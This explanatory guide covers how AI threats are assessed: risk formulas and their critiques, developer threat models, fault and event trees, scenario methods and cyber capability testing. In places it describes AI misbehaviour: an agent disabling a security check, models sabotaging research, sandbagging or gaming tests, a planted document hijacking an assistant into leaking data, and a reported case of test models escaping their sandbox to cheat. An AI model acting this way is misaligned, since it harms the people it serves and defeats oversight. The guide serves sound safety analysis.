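# How to assess whether advanced AI systems threaten large numbers of people

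## What a threat assessment asks, and how AI complicates it

A threat assessment is a structured judgement about whether an actor could cause a particular harm, whether it would try to, and what obstacles it faces. Analysts developed the method to assess rival states and terrorist groups. AI companies, governments and research institutes now apply it to artificial intelligence. They ask whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, whether criminals could use it to shut down a power grid, and whether the system itself might act against the people who run it and, if so, whether they would notice in time.

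A threat assessment uses four terms that everyday speech mixes up: threat, vulnerability, consequence and risk. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) develops at length the example of a town behind a levee. The threat is the river in flood, which engineers describe by how often the water reaches a given height. The vulnerability is the chance that the levee fails in such a flood. The consequence is the loss of life and property that follows, and the risk combines all three. If, to use invented numbers, a dangerous flood comes in one year out of 100, the levee fails in one such flood out of five, and a failure kills 500 people, the risk is 0.01 × 0.2 × 500, or one death a year on average. Strengthening the levee lowers the chance that it fails, and moving houses uphill lowers the number of people killed if it does.

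The distinction matters when something goes wrong. During Hurricane Katrina, the storm surge flowed over some of New Orleans's levees because it was higher than their designers had planned for. Other levees collapsed at lower water levels because the soil under them was weaker than expected. If engineers recorded both only as "flooding", they would not know what to fix.

### Capability, intent and the risk formula

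A river has no plans. Where people are the source of danger, analysts split the threat itself into what an actor can do (capability) and what it wants to do (intent). Greenhough, in *The origin of threat assessment*, traced this idea to a 1958 paper by J. David Singer, a scholar of international conflict, who wrote it as

Threat-Perception = Estimated Capability × Estimated Intent

Because capability and intent are multiplied, the threat is zero if either one is zero. France could destroy British cities with its nuclear weapons, but the British don't worry about this because France has no intent to do so. A sect that wants the world to end but has no means of killing large numbers of people is not much of a threat either, until it acquires them. Singer was writing about disarmament and wanted to reduce capability by moving weapons into the custody of the United Nations. As Greenhough points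 out, the Cold War threat ended instead when the Soviet Union fell, which removed the intent but left the weapons in place.

Later users shortened the formula to "threat = capability × intent", which omits that Singer was describing perceived threat and that both inputs are estimates by the side that feels threatened. Those qualifications are worth keeping for AI, where assessors can at least test capability, but researchers still dispute whether a system has any intent to assess.

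The fuller security formula puts threat back beside the other two terms:

Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence

FEMA's *Definition of Risk*, a training page from the US government's disaster agency, presents multiplying threat, vulnerability and consequence as a widely used approach to risk. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), a report from a think tank that Manhattan Project scientists founded in 1945, applies this approach to AI. Threat covers actors, their intentions and their capabilities. Vulnerability covers weaknesses in software, institutions, and teams of people and machines. Consequence ranges from casualties to lasting damage to institutions.

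The formula is appealing in practice because it directs attention to whichever factor is easiest to change. Vaccination campaigns sharply cut the risk from polio without eliminating the virus, mostly by reducing the number of people it could infect. Cold War hotlines reduced a vulnerability, the chance that one side would misread the other, and arms treaties limited how many warheads could be launched if that happened. But the Federation of American Scientists treats the formula as a heuristic and warns against reading it as a literal equation. The reason comes from a debate among risk analysts that predates today's AI models.

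### Where the multiplication goes wrong

After 2001, the US Department of Homeland Security used versions of the formula to decide which bridges, ports and power stations to protect. In *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox objected that multiplying the three terms ignores correlations among them. Attackers, unlike floods, look for weak targets, so threat tends to be high where vulnerability is high.

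Multiplying average threat by average vulnerability can understate risk if attackers strike when defenses are weak. Suppose a hospital's computer network is wide open on half of all days and perfectly secure on the rest, and attackers can tell which is which. On open days they always attack and always get in, so threat and vulnerability both equal 1. On secure days they stay away, and both equal 0. Each factor averages 0.5, so an assessor who multiplies the averages gets 0.25. But attackers get in on half of all days, so the true figure is 0.5. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together. The formula leaves out the covariance, which is 0.25 in this example.

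The error doesn't affect every estimate equally, so it can change how targets rank. Suppose threat and vulnerability both stay at 0.6 for a second network, giving 0.36. The formula ranks this network above the hospital (0.36 against 0.25), although the hospital is in more danger (0.5 against 0.36), so the money goes to the wrong target. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, treat this kind of reversal as enough to disprove the claim that the formula is useful for allocating defences.

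The assessor can partly fix this by asking how often attackers succeed *on the days when they attack*, rather than how vulnerable the network is on average. They always succeed on those days, so the calculation becomes 0.5 × 1, which gives the right result. The National Research Council accepted that such conditional probabilities can capture dependence in principle. But they cannot easily capture feedback. Once the hospital fixes its vulnerability, for example, the attackers may move to a nearby clinic. The council judged the multiplied formula close to the state of the art for floods, hurricanes and earthquakes, but "not an adequate calculation tool" for terrorism.

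Attackers can also learn things that the defender does not know. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) gives an example in which an attacker chooses between plan A, with a 30% chance of success, and plan B, with a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded against an undefended target. The defender has enough money to cut the toll of one plan to 100,000, or of both plans to 200,000 each. Conventional analysis predicts that the attacker will choose B, so the defender spends the whole budget on defending against it. But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work. There is a 60% chance that it will, in which case the attacker uses it; otherwise the attacker uses A. Defending only against B then saves 540,000 lives on average, while splitting the budget saves 576,000.

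Ezell, a defender of the formula whose work Brown and Cox had criticised, replied that intelligence analysts obviously do consider what terrorists know. Brown and Cox answered that analysts cannot consider knowledge they do not have. Cox preferred models in which the defender works out the attacker's best reply to each possible defence and then picks the defence that holds up best. The critique seems decisive against using the formula to calculate risk, but the formula remains largely sound as a list of things to examine, and the council itself called the threefold breakdown "philosophically suitable". Analysts who want numerical estimates for AI are building models that include the dependencies explicitly.

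### Tool, weak point or actor

In a traditional assessment, the three terms of the formula usually describe different things. In a burglary, for example, the burglar is the threat and the window is the vulnerability. An AI system can be either of these, or a tool that someone uses to do harm. Suppose a company gives an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks over many steps, using software tools) the passwords to its servers. If a thief gets hold of the agent and uses it to break into other firms, it is a tool that adds to human capability. If a stranger hijacks the agent by hiding instructions in a web page it reads, it is a weak point in the company's defences. And if the agent is told to finish a job by Friday and switches off a security check that slows it down, though nobody wanted that, the agent itself is the threat.

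The Federation of American Scientists concludes that the line between threat and vulnerability may blur. If poor oversight lets a powerful system slip out of control, that vulnerability helps produce the threat. In the hospital example, the two factors had separate causes. An assessor who scores threat and vulnerability separately for an AI system may count one problem twice, or miss it because each score looks tolerable.

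Older methods offer limited help. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that the risk methods of the nuclear and aerospace industries depend on engineers being able to list the ways a system might fail before it does. That is hard to do for general-purpose AI, which people use for almost any task. The designers of the standard frameworks for cyberattacks had human attackers in mind and left no place for an AI system acting on its own.

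Whether that gap matters depends on what one thinks AI is. The Federation of American Scientists sorts the debate into three views, and they part most clearly over who counts as the actor:

- On the "mirage" view, AI is overhyped, and the only actors are people: the firms that sell it, the investors who fund it and the officials who buy it. The dangers are fraud, wasted money and systems that fail after someone has come to rely on them. The usual comparisons are with cryptocurrency and with earlier AI booms that ended in disappointment.
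- On the "normal technology" view, AI resembles electricity or steam: powerful, and slow to work its way through institutions. The actor is a person or organisation *using* AI, so an assessor has to study the two together. Misuse by less skilled attackers belongs here, and so does misplaced trust in unreliable systems.
- On the "autonomous power" view, AI systems may become actors in their own right, with abilities and aims that no longer follow directly from what any human wants. The main danger is loss of control. Comparisons with steam seem beside the point to people who hold this view, and they reach instead for biological evolution or pandemics.

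People who hold these views ask different questions about the same evidence. Suppose an AI agent breaks into a practice network in a laboratory test. Someone who holds the mirage view will want to know who designed the test and whether the result would hold on a real, defended network. A normal-technology analyst asks which criminals could get the agent and how quickly hospitals and utilities can patch their systems. An autonomous-power analyst most wants to know what the agent would do with this skill when nobody had asked it to break in.

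All of these are reasonable questions, and an assessor can pursue more than one. But the assessor needs to state which actor each question is about, because otherwise "the model is dangerous" means something different to each reader. The Federation of American Scientists advises policymakers to ask first whether a proposal treats humans, humans with AI, or AI systems as the relevant actor. Its own analysis of global risk relies mostly on the normal-technology and autonomous-power views, and uses the mirage view as a check on hype about particular applications.

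### The order of work

The European Union has an official version of the whole procedure. Its AI Act places special duties on companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk", the law's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) gives those companies a voluntary way to show that they comply. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed, and xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security. Going by the English text in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, a developer that follows that chapter works in roughly this order:

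1. It identifies the systemic risks that could come from the model, using a structured process, and writes scenarios for each.
2. It analyses each risk. This means gathering information that does not depend on the model, testing the model, modelling how the harm would come about, estimating the risk, and watching what happens once the model is on the market.
3. It sets criteria for acceptable risk, compares the results with them, and decides whether to go on developing, selling or using the model.
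4. It applies safety measures to the model, and security measures against theft or unauthorised release, sufficient to keep the risk acceptable.
5. It sends a report to the EU's AI Office before the model goes on sale, keeps that report up to date, and reports serious incidents afterwards.

The parts of the analysis may overlap, and a developer may have to repeat them, because a surprising test result can reveal a scenario that nobody had written down. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes the process as a loop that developers run before major deployment decisions and repeat until every identified risk is acceptable. A developer is exempt from the security commitment for a model that is less capable than one whose parameters anyone can already download, since a thief would gain little by stealing it.

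The Code specifies the order of the steps much more firmly than their content. Developers are supposed to use "state of the art" methods of risk modelling, but Jackson and colleagues point out that the Code does not define the phrase and that experts have not agreed on what it should mean. Two companies could follow every step and reach figures that no one can compare. A developer's best evidence also concerns only one part of the threat as the old formula defines it. The developer can test its own model more thoroughly than anyone else can, but it has no special knowledge of how well a water company protects its pumps or what a terrorist group is planning.

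### Deciding before the evidence is in

Even a well-run assessment faces a problem of timing, because AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks comes slowly and is hard to interpret. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which drew on more than 100 experts, calls this the "evidence dilemma" (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026). Governments may entrench rules that do not work if they act too early, or leave the public exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data.

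According to the report's own figures, in roughly the year before it appeared in February 2026, the coding tasks that AI agents could reliably finish went from ones that take a human programmer under 10 minutes to ones that take about half an hour. An assessment that took that year to complete would have described a system that could handle tasks only about a third as long as those the systems in use by then could handle.

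More testing does not by itself resolve the dilemma, because tests have become harder to trust. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed before release. Brown and Cox found a similar problem with terrorists, who, unlike rivers, respond to being assessed. Test results can also mislead in both directions. The Federation of American Scientists cautions that a jump in test scores may not carry over to reliable performance in the field, and that one failed deployment does not show that the underlying trend is illusory.

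Developers have already had to choose under these conditions. In 2025 several companies tested new models and could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons, though nobody had shown that they would. The companies released the models anyway, but applied extra safeguards without waiting for proof of the danger. If the danger was never real, the safeguards wasted some effort and probably left some biologists' legitimate questions unanswered.

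The Federation of American Scientists also poses the useful question of whether decisive evidence is likely to arrive while there is still time to change course, and whether anyone can speed it up. Timely evidence is fairly likely on whether AI helps people with a laboratory task, since researchers can run a trial and count who succeeds. It is much less likely on loss of control over a very capable system. Some analysts think the harm could arrive before solid evidence does, so they argue from thought experiments and extrapolate from current trends. Others put more weight on how systems fail in actual use and on how slowly high-stakes institutions adopt them.

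## Defining the harm and mapping the pathways to it

Anyone asking whether AI could cause a catastrophe first has to decide how bad an event must be to count, how far ahead to look, and whether to assess a single model, the company that built it or the whole industry. Two assessors who agree on every fact about a model can still disagree about whether it is dangerous if one has 50 deaths in mind and the other the end of civilisation. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) puts these decisions in a separate planning stage because they determine which harms get attention and how much risk is acceptable.

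### Threshold, period and subject

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose systems), sets a numerical threshold for "catastrophic risk". According to the law firm Goodwin's summary, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the threshold is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have helped to create or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded its developer's control. An earlier draft set the number at 100 people, according to a summary by an analyst for the California Assembly.

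Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) sets no numerical threshold for "catastrophic risk". Anthropic uses the term in what it calls the plain meaning, for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems. It addresses SB 53 in separate documents.

These definitions differ so much that an AI-assisted attack that killed 60 people could meet California's and fall far short of Anthropic's. So when Anthropic rates its catastrophic risks as low, there could still be a substantial chance of such an attack, and a reader who assumes the legal definition will be more reassured than they should be.

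California's definition also produces odd results. A thousand ransomware attacks that each did $2 million of damage would cost $2 billion, but no single incident would come close to the threshold. The clause on cyberattacks covers only those without meaningful human oversight, so an attack by a gang that closely supervised its AI agent would seem to fall outside the definition, however many people died. A plain-meaning definition avoids these problems, but then outsiders can't tell exactly when a risk has become catastrophic.

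The period matters because a 1% chance of disaster each year adds up to about a 10% chance over a decade (1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 0.096). Anthropic expects to publish a new risk report every three to six months, so its verdicts describe the present and go out of date quickly. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) add in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that small increases in risk can compound over successive releases even when each release looks acceptable on its own.

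An assessment can cover a single model or a whole company. Developers usually publish a "system card" for each model they release, but Anthropic's risk report covers all the company's activities, including models that only its staff use. It gives both the risk the company adds and the risk if every developer behaved as it does. Including internal models makes sense because a model that is never sold can still tamper with research it helps with. It is harder to define what is being assessed when a model is "open-weight", meaning that anyone can download its parameters, because other people can retrain it. Tse and colleagues recommend judging such a model by the most that a well-resourced group could get out of it after retraining, rather than by its behavior at release.

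### Writing the threat model

After settling the question, the assessor writes a threat model, which describes who could cause which harm, by what steps, and what AI contributes. Anthropic's threat models have five headings, and its entry on sabotage shows what belongs under each.

The *threat* is that models which do much of the work inside an AI company or a government could tamper with code or skew decisions, making a later catastrophe more likely. They might do this because they pursue dangerous goals, persistently or occasionally, or because they make innocent mistakes where the stakes are high. The *role of AI* is to cause the harm autonomously.

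The *magnitude* of harm from sabotage is hard to specify because sabotage mostly does damage through other disasters. Anthropic therefore measures it against those disasters, and prioritizes versions of the threat that would raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by roughly half. If that likelihood were 2%, for example, sabotage would raise it to 3%, which would also raise the expected harm by half.

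Under *likelihood*, Anthropic describes two situations and gives no number. Serious sabotage is very unlikely if models can't reliably carry out complex technical work and people review everything closely. It is highly plausible if models routinely work with as little supervision as senior engineers, in which case the likelihood depends on the models' goals and how well people monitor them. This is more useful than a rating of "low" because readers can check which situation the company is in. Under the last heading, *reason for priority*, Anthropic argues that the harm would rank near the top of its concerns and that work on sabotage gives early practice with harder problems it will face later.

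The same headings work for a more ordinary threat. Here is an invented entry for an attack on a regional power supplier:

| Heading | Entry |
|---|---|
| The threat | A criminal group breaks into the supplier's network and cuts power to 400,000 people in winter to extort a ransom |
| Role of AI | An AI agent does technical work for which the group lacks skilled people. Humans choose the target and negotiate |
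| Magnitude | A short outage mainly costs money. One longer than three days could kill more than 50 people, through cold and failed medical equipment |
| Likelihood | Low while agents fail against monitored networks. Much higher if cheap agents succeed and the control network stays reachable from the offices |
| Reason for priority | Suppliers buy similar equipment, so a method that works once may work again |

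Nobody has time to do this for every conceivable threat. Anthropic thinks that close attention to a few threats produces better safeguards than thin attention to many. It chooses these by combining how likely each threat is with how much damage it would probably do. AI must also clearly add to the danger that other technologies and background conditions already create. If a kind of attack has been rare or not very damaging in the past, Anthropic ranks it lower unless there are specific reasons to expect AI to change the pattern. It ranks threats that give little early warning higher, because prevention matters more for them.

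In February 2026 these criteria led to four priorities: known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, sabotage, and AI that rapidly accelerates research. Cyberattacks by criminals were not among them, although other parts of Anthropic work on those. The power supplier would probably not have made the list either, because the damage is regional and past attacks on power grids have killed few people.

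*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's criteria, which overlap with Anthropic's but also require the risk to be measurable, meaning that someone can build a test that closely tracks the potential for harm. The requirement is understandable, because a company can't manage a threshold it can't measure. But it also means that a threat can drop off the list, however dangerous it is, because nobody has worked out how to test for it.

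### The Shanghai scheme

The Shanghai AI Laboratory, working with the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI, organises the same material differently. Its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) describes each threat by its *deployment environment* (where the model runs, what it can reach and who oversees it), its *threat source* (who or what could set off the harm) and its *enabling capability* (what the model must be able to do for the harm to happen).

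The source of a threat does not have to be malicious. The project page for AI45Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* attributes misuse to an outside attacker, loss of control to the model's own tendency to undermine control, accidents to human error or the model's misjudgement, and society-wide risks to a mismatch between the technology and existing institutions.

The scheme is most helpful for interpreting tests. In one of the lab's experiments, models tried to find a hidden string of text on a practice server. The researchers recorded the environment as an isolated machine with standard hacking tools and internet access, the threat source as a moderately knowledgeable attacker targeting known flaws, and the capability as security knowledge plus general skill at reasoning, coding and using tools. Readers can see from this record that the result is evidence about that sort of attacker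 and only weak evidence about an intelligence agency.

The lab then sets red lines, which are outcomes it considers unacceptable, and yellow lines, which are early warnings that such an outcome may be coming. A model that crosses a yellow line needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. If a model crosses a red line, the lab suspends development or deployment.

Tse and colleagues add a fourth dimension, societal resilience, which is a society's capacity to withstand and recover from the harm. A model crosses the threshold when environment, threat source and capability together exceed what society can absorb. A model that is acceptable in a country whose engineers can run the grid by hand could therefore be unacceptable where they can't. Tse and colleagues want assessors to judge all four dimensions together instead of setting a test for each. That seems right, given how much the dimensions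 interact, but it leaves assessors with no procedure for resolving disagreements.

According to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), Meta's framework starts from a harmful outcome and works back to a scenario that would bring it about, then to the capabilities a model would need. One such outcome is a fully automated break-in at a large company with up-to-date defences. The matching capability is solving complex hacking challenges as reliably as a professional. Meta can test for this capability long before such a break-in occurs, provided it has correctly identified what prevents attackers from succeeding.

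### Trees, bow-ties and control loops

A threat model in any of these formats lists steps without showing how they combine. Engineers use diagrams to show this, and the power supplier is a convenient example for trying them.

An *event tree* runs forward in time from a starting event. The analyst lists the safeguards that come into play after it, in order, assigns a probability to each fork, and calculates the chance of each ending. Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 20% chance in a given year that a criminal group with an AI agent makes a serious attempt on the supplier. Half of these attempts get into the office network, and one in ten of those intrusions reaches the separate network that controls the substations. Staff then catch the intruders 60% of the time. Otherwise the power goes off, and engineers restore it within three days in three cases out of four.

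| Ending | Calculation | Chance in a year |
|---|---|---|
| No serious attempt | 0.8 | 80% |
| Attackers stay outside | 0.2 × 0.5 | 10% |
| Attackers reach only the offices | 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.9 | 9% |
| Staff catch them in the control network | 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.6 | 0.6% |
| Outage of up to three days | 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.75 | 0.3% |
| Longer outage | 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.25 | 0.1% |

To see what AI contributes, the analyst fills in the tree again for a world without it. If serious attempts would be half as likely (10%) and half as many intruders would reach the control network (5%), the chance of a long outage would be 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.4 × 0.25, or 0.025% a year. The risk with AI is four times as high, so AI accounts for three-quarters of it, even though it changed nothing at the other three forks.

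Each probability in an event tree has to be conditional on the events before it, as with the hospital network that attackers hit only on its open days. The tree's 0.4 failure rate for staff would still be right if they caught 90% of intruders in drills, because intruders who have reached the control network are better than the average intruder. Using 0.1 instead would make a long outage look a quarter as likely as it is. An event tree also leaves out any pathway whose starting event wasn't listed and, like the risk formula, works poorly for attackers who adapt.

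A *fault tree* works backward from one unwanted event, such as a hospital losing all power, to the failures that would cause it. The hospital loses all power if the grid supply fails AND the backup generator fails. The grid supply fails if an attack succeeds OR a bad storm hits OR equipment breaks down. The analyst gets a list of the smallest combinations of failures that are enough to cause the event, which engineers call minimal cut sets, and can calculate the event's probability if the failure rates are known. Every combination here includes the generator failing, so a second generator would help against attacks, storms and equipment faults.

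Fault trees don't represent timing well. A generator with a day's fuel counts as working, though it won't help on the third day of an outage. Building a fault tree also requires knowing the system's parts. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) points out that engineers can break a power network down into generators, lines and breakers with known failure rates, but nobody can do this for a neural network. Retraining changes how the system makes decisions, and a capable system may fail in a way that nobody included in the fault tree.

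A *bow-tie diagram* joins the two kinds of tree in the middle. The knot is the moment when things get out of hand, which here is when the supplier loses control of its substations. The causes are on the left, with the barriers meant to stop each one, and the consequences are on the right, with the barriers meant to limit each one. The diagram fits on one page, and a manager can quickly see which path has only one barrier. But barriers that look separate on the page may fail together. Suppose one stolen administrator password lets intruders both silence the alarms on the left and delete the backup systems on the right. If that raised the chance of a failed restoration from 25% to 75%, the yearly chance of a long outage would rise from 0.1% to 0.3% without any change to the diagram.

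*System-theoretic process analysis*, or STPA, deals with accidents in which no component fails. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed the approach behind it. The analyst lists the losses to avoid and draws a diagram showing which people and machines give commands, what they control, and what information they get back. For each command, the analyst asks how harm could result if the controller fails to give it, gives it when it shouldn't, gives it too early or too late, or stops it too soon or continues it too long.

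Suppose the supplier runs an AI agent of its own that can disconnect districts to keep the grid stable. If it relies on a meter reading that is ten minutes old, it might disconnect a district unnecessarily, and people would lose their heating. A fault tree built from component failures would probably omit this case, because the meter works and the agent follows its instructions. STPA produces a list of unsafe commands, explanations of how each could come about, and rules to prevent them, such as refusing to act on old readings. It gives no probabilities, so it doesn't show which problem to fix first, and it misses whatever lies outside the diagram, such as a contractor's forgotten account.

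### Searching for pathways systematically

All of these diagrams depend on someone thinking of the right starting event, top event or controller. Wisakanto and colleagues try to make that step more systematic by adapting probabilistic risk assessment, which nuclear and aerospace engineers use to estimate the chance of rare accidents. They have assessors use a taxonomy to search the system for hazards before estimating anything.

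The taxonomy divides an AI system and its surroundings into capabilities, domain knowledge, affordances (what the system can reach and act on, such as the internet) and impact domains (the individuals, institutions and ecosystems that could be harmed). Each category branches into narrower levels, down to individual hazards. The upper levels are meant to cover everything, but the lowest list only examples, so assessors have to add their own from incident databases, experts, and catalogues such as MITRE ATT&CK, a list of known cyberattack techniques.

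Assessors then take each item in turn, hold the others fixed, and imagine it at the highest level the system could plausibly reach. For the supplier's agent, they might keep its skill the same and ask what it could do with access to every substation instead of one. They look for harm through competence, where the system succeeds at something nobody wants, and through incompetence, where it fails at something people need. The agent might skilfully conceal faults to meet a reliability target, or it might misread a sensor and black out a town. Wisakanto and colleagues expect the larger harms to come from competence, and note that standard tests are better at finding incompetence.

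Assessors then consider combinations, because hazards that look harmless apart can be serious together. Forty items make 780 pairs and 9,880 groups of three, so the framework has assessors go through the pairs but rely on catalogues of threats that people already know or have imagined for larger groups.

Finally, assessors trace each pathway forward from the system to the harm, with tools such as event trees, and backward from the harm to the system, with tools such as fault trees. In one of the paper's examples, an AI assistant takes in outside documents, and an attacker plants one with hidden instructions. The assistant later retrieves it while answering a routine question and forwards private data to a stranger. Working backward from the leaked data can reveal what the forward search missed, such as an ability that the leak requires but nobody listed. Assessors also note how harm grows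 along the pathway, for instance when many hospitals rely on similar models and make the same mistake.

Covering this much means analysing each part in less detail. Wisakanto and colleagues say they prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. That preference is sensible for a first pass over a new system, but a supplier deciding whether to spend money on alarms or generators would still want the detailed tree.

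### The pathways nobody has thought of

No taxonomy makes the list of harms complete, and Wisakanto and colleagues do not claim otherwise. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the central limitation of risk analysis for frontier AI. When regulators review a new drug, they may not know how often it damages the liver, but they know what liver damage is, how to detect it and roughly what it costs. Medicine took more than a century to develop the vocabulary and reporting systems that make this possible. Analysts of AI risk often lack a list of harms to assign probabilities to.

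People tend to fill the gap with what has already happened. Carpenter and colleagues call this the Lucretius problem, after the Roman poet who wrote that people take the largest thing they have seen for the largest there is. Anthropic's comparison with history is vulnerable to this problem. It keeps effort away from science fiction, but a pathway that AI opens for the first time has no history, and the exception for "specific reasons" helps only once somebody has thought of such a reason.

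Developers' own procedures for identifying risks seem limited. Ziosi and colleagues report that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* criticises one developer for having no procedure to look for new kinds of risk before release, and for requiring tests by expert attackers only after a model has crossed a capability threshold.

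Carpenter and colleagues propose adapting a method from terrorism insurance to AI. The US government asks insurers to estimate their losses from attacks that have never happened. In one recent request, it described a radioactive car bomb at a named street corner in Atlanta, including the hour and wind direction, and asked for the likely property damage, lost business and injury claims. For AI, one team would write scenarios in similar detail, and insurance underwriters, who price risks, would estimate each scenario's likelihood and cost. Decision-makers would get a summary, and the teams would then repeat the process using what they had learned.

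The underlying mathematics is a standard insurance model in which the total loss over a period is the sum of the losses from however many events occur:

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

Here N(t) is the number of events up to time t and each Z is the loss from one of them. In the simplest version, the expected loss per year is the expected number of events per year times the average loss. Nobody can estimate either figure for an event that nobody has described. Carpenter and colleagues therefore sort possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined and those that nobody has imagined. The scenario-writing is meant to move events out of the last group.

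Suppose AI could cause five kinds of catastrophe, each with a 1% chance a year and a cost of $10 billion. The true expected loss is $500 million a year. An analyst who counts only the one kind that has already occurred estimates $100 million, even with perfect figures for it. A scenario team that thinks of two more kinds raises the estimate to $300 million, which halves the error from relying on history alone.

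The procedure can also lower estimates. A frightened person can assign any probability to "AI takes down the grid", but once someone writes it out as steps, each step needs a probability, and the product is often small. Carpenter and colleagues want the scenario writers and the underwriters to work independently, which seems wise, since people who have spent weeks on a story tend to find it convincing. They also favour scenarios that describe in detail the causes and what might limit the damage, so that underwriters have something to base their estimates on.

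The chance of that exact bomb going off at that corner on that morning is practically zero, so an underwriter has to decide what wider class of attacks the scenario stands for. If two scenarios stand for overlapping classes, the underwriter counts the shared losses twice. Terrorism insurers know what buildings and hospital stays cost, but nobody has comparable cost figures for a government that gradually loses control of its own software, so the underwriters' estimates for such a case would be educated guesses.

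Carpenter and colleagues accept that their approach can't eliminate the deeper ambiguity. In the example above, $200 million of expected loss is still missing, and no one could tell that from the $300 million estimate. Watching for when the scenario team stops producing new ideas doesn't help much either, since the team may have covered most of the possibilities or may just have run out of imagination. Anthropic's February report describes eight pathways to sabotage and adds a section called "Other pathways", so readers at least know that the list is open.

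## Measuring what an AI system can do

A threat model lists the steps an attacker must complete, and a dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do some of them. In the hypothetical attack on a regional power supplier, AI doubled the share of intruders who get from the office network into the network that controls the substations. Nobody can safely check that on a real supplier, so an evaluator has to build a practice network, test a model on it, and decide how much to infer about real networks from the results.

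### Designing the test

The evaluator should take the tasks from the steps where AI matters most. Many early cyber tests came instead from "capture the flag" competitions, in which players solve security puzzles to find hidden text. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) describes how the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, moved from adapting these puzzles to building "cyber ranges", which are simulated networks of many machines. The institute designed them with the needs of risk modelling in mind.

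A hacking puzzle tests one skill at a time, but a real attack requires dozens of steps in sequence. Suppose an attack takes 32 steps, and a model gets each one right 95% of the time and can't retry. It will complete 0.95³², or about 19%, of its attempts. If it improves to 98% per step, it will complete about 52%. A model with excellent puzzle scores may therefore rarely finish an attack, and a small improvement at each step can look like a sudden leap in overall ability.

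A score also needs a human baseline, which should come from the kind of people whose scarcity holds the attack back. The criminals in the power-supplier example lack skilled hackers, so the evaluator would want to know how long a skilled hacker would take on the same task. The AI Security Institute estimates that people would need 20 hours to complete The Last Ones, its 32-step simulation of an attack on a company.

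The institute also measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in experts' working time, that the model can complete with a given reliability. In February 2026 the institute estimated that the horizon for cyber tasks at 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Its estimate the previous November had been eight months. The change raised the implied growth over a year from nearly threefold to nearly sixfold, and newer models soon exceeded the faster estimate too.

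Next, the evaluator tries to get the model's best performance by giving it tools, instructions and time, which is called *capability elicitation*. A model that can run commands and read the output will usually do better than one that can only suggest them. Performance also depends on how much text the model may process. The February estimate assumed a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, but The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* mentions range runs of 100 million. A criminal has no reason to stop at an evaluator's limit. The institute also thinks it may slightly underestimate open-weight models, because it didn't tune its tests for them.

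The evaluator must then decide whether to leave the safeguards on, because a score from one setting is a poor guide to the other. Public versions of leading models often refuse to help with hacking, and a refusal counts as a failure, so a test with safeguards on measures what ordinary customers get. Turning the safeguards off lets the evaluator measure the model's underlying skill, which could be used by a thief with a stolen copy or a customer who finds a way around the refusals.

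Scoring is easiest when a program can check the result, but someone still has to examine how the model got it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal hacking test had escaped their closed environment and broken into systems at Hugging Face, another AI company. They obtained information that helped them cheat, according to *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS. A score earned that way would overstate how well the models solve the test's problems, although the break-in was itself strong evidence of skill.

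Finally, the evaluator states which abilities the result shows or rules out. A model that completes The Last Ones can break into at least one small, weakly defended network under the conditions of the test. Ruling out an ability is much harder. When OpenAI described early results for its forthcoming Astra model in August 2026, it said only that it could not rule out the highest cyber rating on its own scale.

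### Why failures prove less than successes

A model may fail a test because it lacks the skill, or because it had poor instructions, the wrong tools or too little time. It may also have recognised the test and deliberately underperformed. A failed test therefore gives only a lower bound on what the model can do.

The Decoder notes that the institute's ranges can't show whether a model failed because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan. The difference would matter to the power supplier, because a criminal could keep track of the plan and leave the technical steps to the model.

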